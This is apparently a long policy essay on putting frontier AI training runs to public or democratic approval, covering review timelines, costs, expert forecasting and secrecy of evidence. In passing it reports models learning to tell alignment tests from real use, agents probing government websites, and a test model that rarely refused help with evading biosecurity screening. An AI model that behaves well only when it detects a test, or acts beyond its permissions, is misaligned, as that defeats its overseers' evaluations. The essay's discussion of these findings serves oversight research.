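New models appear more often than this, because several companies train at once and post-train their older models. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini came out in September 2024, its o1 in December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April. The average gap was about ten weeks. OpenAI alone kept a similar pace in 2026. It gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned the launch.

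The number of decisions a public body would face depends on the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, or about 20 new ones during 2026. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios give totals of 10 and 80 for the start of 2027. The true number may be near the low end, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. For the lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had found 33 by mid-2025, so reaching that range would mean roughly 20 to 80 new models a year.

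A threshold that moved with the frontier would produce far fewer cases than a fixed one. Epoch AI also counted how many models each year used more than a tenth of the operations of the largest run. The historical median is three, and Epoch AI projects 11 in 2030 in its central scenario. If each decision took 90 days, 11 cases a year would keep about three panels busy at any one time. The roughly 57 models a year that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030 would need 14 panels.

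### How long public decisions take

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It has since become faster, and in December 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming about a year and a half after accepting the application. President Trump's order of May 2025 sets an 18-month limit for new reactors.

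Environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years, and in 2025 it let applicants pay extra for a statement within one year. The Interior Department promised full statements in about 28 days for some energy projects, which leaves little time for anyone outside the department to read a draft.

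Citizens' assemblies have been quicker than either. South Korea's panel on the Shin-Gori reactors took 89 days from the launch of its organizing committee to its recommendation, and the Cambridge review board took four or five months. The French climate convention, which had a much broader question, met from October 2019 to June 2020. Austria held its referendum on Zwentendorf about four months after passing the law for it, and Britain voted on leaving the European Union six months after its referendum act. Some of this time is hard to cut. American states must send ballots to soldiers and citizens abroad 45 days before a federal election, and a national vote on a training run would presumably need the same lead time.

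The reviews of AI models in 2026 were much shorter. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited launch and the reported approval of its general release. A provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act would last up to 45 days. These periods suit a finished model that officials can test, and none was meant for public deliberation.

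Suppose the company behind the example run applies on 1 January 2027 and could start that day. Suppose also that each procedure takes as long as its precedent. The last column of the table shows how much the world's largest run would grow during the wait if runs elsewhere kept growing fivefold a year.

| Procedure and precedent | Wait | Pretraining starts | Post-training ends | Growth of the largest run |
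|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | None | 1 January 2027 | 9 June 2027 | None |
| Citizens' assembly, South Korea | 3 months | 1 April 2027 | 7 September 2027 | 1.5-fold |
| Referendum, Britain | 6 months | 1 July 2027 | 7 December 2027 | 2.2-fold |
| Licensing board, 18-month limit | 18 months | 1 July 2028 | 7 December 2028 | 11-fold |
| Impact statement, two-year limit | 2 years | 1 January 2029 | 9 June 2029 | 25-fold |

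The example run is three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, a lead that the trend would erase in about eight months. An assembly or a referendum could approve the run while it was still at the frontier, but a board that took as long as reactor licensing does would approve it too late, which would affect the company much as a refusal would. The trend would slow if the same law also delayed the company's rivals.

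### What waiting costs

At $3 per chip-hour, the example run's chips cost $25.2 million a day even when idle. Waiting 30 days would cost $756 million, 45 days about $1.1 billion, and 90 days about $2.3 billion, nearly as much as the pretraining. An 18-month wait would cost almost $14 billion.

These figures are upper limits on the computing cost, because a company would soon put idle chips to other work, such as answering customers' questions, running experiments or post-training an existing model. Demand for such work is strong. OpenAI had so little spare capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. If the other work were worth $2.40 per chip-hour, the computing cost of a 30-day wait would fall from $756 million to $151 million. The company would still lose whatever it could have earned by having the new model a month earlier,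 and perhaps its lead over competitors.

Waiting would also give the company time to improve its algorithms. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, the same number of operations would accomplish about 31 percent more after 90 days. The company could therefore reach its original goal with 76 days of pretraining instead of 100, and would finish 66 days late rather than 90. This works only if its researchers keep making progress during the wait and the permit lets them use what they learn.

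Anthropic's decision to put off its own pretraining by at least six weeks suggests that investors can tolerate such a delay. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. However, the essay announcing the delay also contained other news, and a company that chooses its own delay can pick a convenient time.

### Ways to shorten approval

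A law written for training runs could fit the main steps into 90 days. In the first month, a board's staff would test the company's security by attacking it, check its forecasts and publish a draft impact statement. The second month would be for comments and a hearing. In the third, an assembly would meet for three weekends and vote. If the company applied 90 days before its chips became available, it would lose no training time to the review.

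That timetable requires a standing body, since finding and briefing a new panel can take two or three months by itself. But a standing body is more exposed to lobbying than a new panel would be.

Much of the review could also take place while the company builds the data centre. Even xAI's Colossus, a famously quick project, took 122 days to build. Nuclear law similarly lets a company have a site approved and a reactor design certified before it applies to build a particular plant. A board could examine the building's security and the company's safety record early too. But the company may not settle its training methods until a few weeks before the run, so an early approval would rest on old plans and on test results from an outdated model. A finished building full of chips would also put pressure on anyone who had yet to decide. Companies that rent existing chips would gain nothing from this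 option.

Alternatively, one permit could cover a family of runs, such as every run of up to 3×10^27 operations that the company starts within a year using broadly the same methods. Five runs would then need one review instead of five. But the public would no longer judge each run separately, and the fourth might produce a model far more capable than anyone expected when the permit was issued. The permit should therefore lapse if a model does much better on dangerous tasks than the company had forecast.

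Lighter review for less risky runs would save the most work. If only runs above a tenth of the largest run's compute needed a full decision, the public would consider perhaps three to 11 a year. But companies would have a reason to stay just under the limit, and the rule could miss important runs, since some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Checkpoints avoid idle chips because the company starts at once and the body decides while the run continues. If the body refuses on day 30, the company has wasted $756 million of computing. Leaving the chips idle for those 30 days would have cost the same amount whatever the body decided. With a 10 percent chance of refusal, the expected loss under a checkpoint is about $76 million. A checkpoint also provides evidence that no application can contain. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong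 a model will be after pretraining, and the company can measure loss without stopping the chips.

By day 30, however, the example run would have used about 9×10^26 operations, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's entire run. The company would already have a model that someone might want to steal, and nobody would have approved the run. Loss also doesn't reflect whatever reinforcement learning adds later. It is therefore better to use checkpoints in addition to permission at the start, which could at least require adequate security, than instead of it.

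### Deemed approval

A deadline can shorten a review only if missing it has a consequence. Under deemed approval, the company may go ahead if the reviewer misses the deadline. OpenAI proposed such a rule in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, for cases where CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish evaluating a model before release.

In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that models would be released unexamined when CAISI was overworked, which it calls the reverse of ordinary precaution. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the institute expects experts to be the main shortage, since AI companies can pay them far more. It suggests either scaling CAISI's funding with the number of models or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

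Suppose officials can review two runs a month and companies submit three. Under deemed approval, a third of the runs go ahead without a completed review, and companies can increase that share by applying at the same time. If every late review gets an extension instead, the backlog grows by one run a month. After a year, 12 runs are waiting, and clearing them would take six months if no new ones arrived. Extensions keep unreviewed runs from starting for a while, but they cannot make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers.

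Under American drug law, a form of deemed approval lets a company begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. This can work because the first trials usually involve a few dozen people who have agreed to take part, and the agency can stop a trial later. A stolen frontier model might harm people who never agreed to the risk, and a regulator could not then stop its use. For the example run, a missed deadline should lead to an extension and a public explanation. Deemed approval might be acceptable for much smaller runs.

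Merger law has a better way to deal with slow applicants. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, a further 30-day period begins only after the companies supply them. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not use up the review period by answering slowly.

### Is public approval too slow?

One argument against requiring democratic approval for each training run is that public bodies decide more slowly than AI advances, so the requirement would delay runs for a long time, and the delay would do more harm than good.

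Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move slowly compared with AI. In the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Legislation can be that slow, but Congress would need to pass a permit law only once, and bodies acting under an existing law can be quick. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with export controls. Deliberation takes longer than an order from an official, but South Korea completed a deliberation in 89 days. That is about as long as the gap between record-setting models, so an assembly would probably have to update its evidence once before it voted.

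The second premise is true only if the review starts when the chips are ready. A company that applies 90 days earlier doesn't have to wait, though it has to commit to the outline of its plan sooner than it would like.

Whether delay does more harm than good depends on the size of the risk. If the example run's model would speed up medicine enough to save 100,000 lives a year, a 90-day delay would lead to about 25,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the run also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths, and a review that reduced the risk by just over 3 percent would save more lives than the delay lost. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, and even a review that removed the risk completely would save fewer lives than the delay lost. People who disagree about speed may be disagreeing about this probability.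 The calculation also assumes that no rival trains a similar model in the meantime.

### Whether the pace is fixed

AI companies changed the speed of development several times in 2026, although the discussion above treats it as fixed. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It later paused training again because its agents had probed government websites, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

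Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he does want the law to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one; for now, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

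Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The voluntary rule would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed law 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating such an agreement.

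These proposals range from two weeks to many years, and choosing among them is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the choice with Amodei, whose company is winning the race he wants to slow. OpenAI likewise says in its blueprint, reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's markup, that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single company. If so, it is circular to reject public approval because it would interfere with the companies' schedules, since the public would be deciding, in part, whether those schedules are acceptable.

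A slow approval procedure is not necessarily a good way to slow AI down. An 18-month queue would delay a harmless run as much as a dangerous one, and nobody would have chosen the length of the delay. If the public wants slower development, a fast procedure would let it vote within 90 days to make the example run wait a year.

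## Who has the knowledge to judge a run

A fast procedure is only useful if voters can understand what they are voting on. It is difficult to solve this by leaving questions of fact to experts and questions of value to the public, because much of the work of judging a run involves both at once. The questions of fact include what the example run's model will be able to do, and the main question of value is how much danger is worth accepting.

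### Where facts and values mix

Suppose testers try 30 times to steal the weights of the company's current model and fail every time. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. It takes about 300 attempts, all failures, to bring that figure down to 1 percent. Whether a board should demand 30 attempts or 300 depends on how bad a theft would be and how much the extra testing would cost, which is not a statistical judgment.

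The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want stronger evidence that a medicine contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do.

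Jeffrey's reply does not save the division of labour, because experts have to make such choices themselves to reach a probability. Someone who estimates the chance of a theft, for example, has to decide which attackers to consider, which past break-ins are comparable and how far to trust the tests. Rudner had anticipated the reply and answered that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

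Drug regulation has disputes of this kind. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked 11 outside advisers whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug the following June, because it removed a protein from patients' brains and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help them. Both sides had the same trial results, but they disagreed partly about what the results meant and partly about how much proof to demand when patients have few alternatives.

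Expert disagreement causes a similar problem. When two teams' risk estimates fall on either side of a legal limit, the method used to average them can decide whether the run is legal. If the estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, so the run is illegal. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is about 1 in 32,000, so the run is legal. There are technical arguments for each method, but the ordinary average gives more weight to the more worried team, so choosing it is partly a choice to be cautious.

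The distinction between facts and values is still useful. Some questions are almost purely factual, such as how low the model's loss will go, and others are almost purely about values, such as whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. For the questions in between, experts can at least show the public where they made a choice, for example by reporting the risk under both averages.

### What experts can predict before a run

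Experts can predict the loss best. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then averages the results. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, the result for that word is 0.69. At 80 percent, it is 0.22.

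As long as the training method stays the same, loss falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. A common formula is

loss = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is the number of operations, E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, and researchers fit a and b to the results of small runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. For the example run, a ten-thousandth is 3×10^23 operations, which would cost about $250,000. A licensing board could easily require the company to repeat a few such runs while its staff watched.

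The forecast is less reliable when the company has changed its methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A board relying on small runs could therefore expect a weaker model than the company ends up with.

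Outsiders got their first good look at a leading company's loss figures in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5, even though they would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the probability the models typically gave to the correct next token rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and by 17 percent a year in the second.

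Extending the old trend in January 2026 would have predicted that a year's progress at the new rate would take seven years. The formula relates loss to computation rather than time, so this does not refute it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with operations on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders cannot check how regular its progress has been.

Experts also disagree about why the trend changed. A forum writer argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a large stock of computing power at once. If so, progress could slow again once the company has caught up. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027, which could speed up progress further.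 The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. A public body considering a run planned for 2028 would get a different forecast from each expert.

Someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would still know little about what the model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, despite nearly three years of improvements. Most of the improvement came from post-training, as with the three Claude Sonnet models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and estimated that capabilities at a fixed loss rise about half as fast as those of the best open models. The estimate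 may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

Particular abilities are harder still to predict. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, exaggerates slightly when he says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. But some abilities arrive very suddenly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and asked three OpenAI models to break into it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times. GPT-6 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-5.6. An application to train GPT-6 Astra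 that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have reported a score of zero on this test.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its outer filters off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. A plan written before training could not have shown how often either version would refuse.

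Test results from earlier models are the best available substitute, but they have problems too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety tests across 192 models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. Eight good scores may therefore amount to far fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence. Models may also behave well only because they recognize a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake.

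### How reliable the experts are

Experts know more about AI than other people do, but their forecasts have often been poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists came closer, but a panel relying on either group would have planned for the wrong outcome.

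The wording of a question can affect experts' answers as much as it affects the result of a referendum. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

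The best recent evidence on judging safety plans comes from Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026). They had an AI model write proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the one the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best AI model agreed 60 percent of the time.

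The 77 percent figure probably overstates how much experts agree, because the study kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and tended to agree. Even on those pairs, an expert would differ from the label almost one time in four. The study also could not test whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

The low score for AI models matters because an overworked board might want to use them as advisers. Models do much better when there is a clear measure of success. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt's result with less than half the computation. A board could reasonably have AI models check the company's loss forecast, but it should be much slower to trust their opinion of a safety plan.

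### Experts' ties and public staff

Many of the people who understand frontier training best have a financial interest in it. An engineer with $5 million in company shares loses $50,000 if a refusal to authorize a run lowers the share price by 1 percent. Financial pressure can continue after an employee leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who declined risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

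Independent research also depends on the companies. METR could analyse OpenAI's loss only because OpenAI published it, and SecureBio needed the company's permission to test its model. Even the TASTE study came from two Anthropic employees and a participant in the company's fellowship programme. A body that relied on such work should know who paid for it, though these ties do not make the work wrong. Critics of the companies have ties too, since many AI safety non-profits depend on a few donors who are especially worried about catastrophe.

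Excluding everyone with a tie to an AI developer would leave few people who had ever trained a frontier model. A statute could instead make witnesses disclose their interests and hold the board's staff to stricter rules, such as having to sell their shares and wait two years after leaving before joining an applicant. The board would have to pay well to recruit anyone on those terms.

Public bodies are already short of people with this knowledge. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that parliaments, local governments and electoral commissions mostly cannot evaluate the AI tools they buy for public consultations, and that government hiring practices and pay make it hard to recruit people who can. As a result, they depend on the vendors. The main exception is Britain's AISI, a government body that designed the network GPT-6 Astra broke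 into, but it had hired some of its senior people from AI companies.

Besides reading the application, the staff would have to check for cheating, which no citizens' panel could do for itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a company could cheat if the law limited how low a model's loss may go. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero. That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler ones might not be. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to draw out abilities that the company had hidden.

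### What lay panels on AI have shown

Ordinary people have discussed AI in several organized exercises. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than its ability to explain its decisions. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, jurors preferred the more accurate system even if it gave no reasons. For uses outside medicine, such as screening job applicants, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. The jurors were able to weigh the same trade-off differently in different cases, which is part of what a panel on the example run would have to do.

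Meta's Community Forum of October 2023 was much larger but shallower. It brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who talked online in small groups and questioned experts. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll, which asks participants the same questions before and after the discussion. After the discussion, most participants in each country found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. In Belgium, 60 citizens chosen by lottery spent three weekends in early 2024 writing advice on the European Union's AI policy.

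These exercises show what people concluded more clearly than how much they learned. A change of opinion could come from better information, a persuasive speaker or pressure from other participants. The Oregon reviews provide stronger evidence of learning because researchers tested voters' knowledge, but Oregon's ballot measures were less technical than an AI training run.

None of the panels on AI had to approve or reject a real training run. They mostly discussed how AI should behave or what governments should do about it, which are largely questions of value, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars over the answer. Their work therefore supports asking citizens how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show how well citizens would assess a 100-page security report that two experts read in opposite ways. The closest evidence comes from the Cambridge review board and the South Korean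 reactor panel, whose members weighed conflicting testimony about particular projects.

AI tools could help lay members with the technical material. Weinberg suggests plain-language summaries during a session and explanations that adjust to each person's background. He warns that people who receive different explanations may argue from different facts, and that automatic summaries tend to drop unusual opinions. A panel on the example run would have another problem, because the best tool might come from the applicant or its main rival.

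### Three ways to combine experts and citizens

In one arrangement, experts advise and citizens decide. This lets citizens openly settle questions that mix facts and values. But they may only appear to decide, because whoever writes the briefing can hide disagreement among the experts behind wording they all accept. Experts who disagree should therefore write their own pages of the briefing, and the citizens should see the range of estimates before any average.

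Alternatively, citizens could set a limit on risk and experts could apply it to each run. This is quicker and treats companies more consistently. Nuclear regulation works somewhat like this, though the commissioners set the limit themselves. In 1986 they decided that reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of 1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. The method suits risks that engineers can calculate. For AI, as the two averages showed, experts could decide the outcome by choosing a formula. Citizens could prevent this by requiring that any run with risk estimates on both sides of the limit come back to them.

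In a third arrangement, rival teams of experts argue their cases before a lay panel. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" in which scientists from neighbouring fields would hear both sides and rule only on the facts. Minnesota's governor tried to set one up in 1977 for a dispute over a power line, but it never met, partly because farmers and power companies could not agree on what it should decide. A lay panel that rules on the whole question would avoid that difficulty.

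Such a panel would have to judge between experts without being expert itself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed what a novice can use to do this: how well each side answers the other, what other experts think of them, their interests, and their past record. For AI, the record may be the most useful, because many forecasts can be checked within months. Suppose one team had given GPT-6 Astra a 90 percent chance of breaking into AISI's network and another had given it 20 percent. A standard score squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so if the model did break in, the teams would get 0.01 and 0.64, where lower is better. A panel would learn little from one such forecast but a lot from 50. The score cannot settle which team is right about catastrophes, because a team that puts the chance of one this year at 1 in 1,000 and a team that puts it at 1 in a million both expect none.

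Debate alone is unlikely to get the teams to agree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 people who were very worried about AI into a long discussion with 11 who were not. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower most of humanity by 2100 had fallen only from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. But both groups could name future events that would change their minds, such as a trusted evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. A panel on the example run could ask each team which result from the day-30 tests would change its advice, and write the answers into the permit as conditions for continuing.

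Rival teams can also make specialists look evenly divided when most of them agree. If 95 of 100 specialists think the company's security is inadequate, a debate between one from each side hides that majority. An anonymous survey of the wider field, published before the hearing, would correct the impression at little cost, although the specialists surveyed would have the same conflicts of interest as the debaters.

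## Deciding in public when the facts are secret

Rival experts can only argue about evidence they have seen, but some of the evidence on the example run would help thieves or attackers if it leaked. A public body therefore has to decide how much of the evidence it can read and how much it can show everyone else.

### What the file would contain

A full file would describe the planned run and report what testers had learned from the company's current model. The table sorts the file's contents by the harm that disclosing them could do.

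| Part of the file | Harm if it leaks | Who could misuse it | What a decider loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the current model, and later of the day-30 checkpoint | Very high and permanent | Anyone with enough chips to run them | Little, if independent testers can use the model |
| Detailed test results on weapons or hacking | Very high, at least until defenders act | Terrorists, criminals, hostile states | The best evidence of what the next model might do |
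| Security arrangements | High until the company closes the gaps | Thieves and foreign intelligence services | Any way to judge the risk of theft |
| Training methods | Moderate to high | Rival companies and states | A check on the company's forecasts |
| Commercial plans | Low, and mostly to the company | Competitors and share traders | Some idea of the benefits and of the pressure to release |

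Some of the most dangerous information is of little use to a board. It has little need for the model's weights, for instance, because its staff can test the model on the company's own machines. Test results are a harder problem, because a page that shows a board how far the current model can help someone make a pathogen might also show a terrorist which steps to ask about.

Training methods are easy to leak because an engineer can remember them. A technique that halved the computation for a run like the example would save a rival $1.25 billion and might also help a less careful developer reach the frontier sooner.

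Other secrets need to be kept only for a limited time. A report on a security gap does little harm once the company has closed the gap, and a launch date is no longer secret once the launch happens. But until the board announces its decision, anyone who knows that it will refuse the run could sell the company's shares.

The size of the run, its purpose, the criteria for approval and most of the conditions would help no attacker.

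### The unpublished American framework

The Trump administration has kept much more than technical details secret. Its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models should be covered by the government's voluntary pre-release reviews. The order also called for a framework for those reviews, and officials completed one around the end of July.

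Within days, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the framework's details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview.

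Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records' value is "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret process. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

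Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The records are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release.

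Secrecy is much easier to justify for some of these records than for others. The government has a fair reason to protect the messages, because a thief would want to know which outside firms hold an unreleased model. It treated the draft order as the record of its legal authority and cited only the protection for privileged advice and internal deliberation. Knowing which statute the government relies on would not help an attacker. Officials have already gone over the framework with the companies under review, so they are mainly keeping it from everyone else.

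In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, accepted that the government could withhold parts of the framework for security but insisted that it publish the standards, requirements and structure. That division seems right. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could use secret criteria to make a model's release depend on its political output. A board that judged the example run by unpublished criteria could do the same without voters or Congress knowing.

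### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes publishing the evidence would be dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are not shared by the new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers.

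The secrecy is easy to defend, because replacing encryption takes time. Even the two companies do not expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027. But a board considering either company's next training run would want to know how much of the internet the weaknesses affect, how much of the work the model did, and how soon someone else might find them. The statement covers none of this and gives no date for publishing more.

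Anthropic had been more open in July, when the findings affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to a cryptography blog's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone with the code can run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but a human expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

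Independent cryptographers can do neither for the December findings. If an attack is practical, outsiders could partly make up for this by encrypting messages and asking the company to decrypt them. If the company succeeded, it would prove that the attack works without revealing the method, though it would reveal which algorithm was weak.

### Jurors, clearances and protective orders

Governments have several ways to share a secret with only a few people. The most obvious for a citizens' assembly is to give its members security clearances. Top-secret clearances often take more than six months, and investigators look into debts, drug use and foreign ties. If this screening excluded everyone with close relatives abroad, the assembly would no longer be representative of the country.

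Jurors in American spy trials don't need security clearances, even to read documents that the public in the courtroom cannot see, under the security rules that accompany the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. However, they often don't see the full documents, because the act lets prosecutors substitute a summary if the judge finds that it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.

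An assembly is much bigger than a jury, so leaks are more likely. If each of 150 members had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for 15 members. The assembly could therefore choose 15 of its members by lot to read the sensitive pages in a guarded room, question the testers, and tell the other 135 whether the summary was fair.

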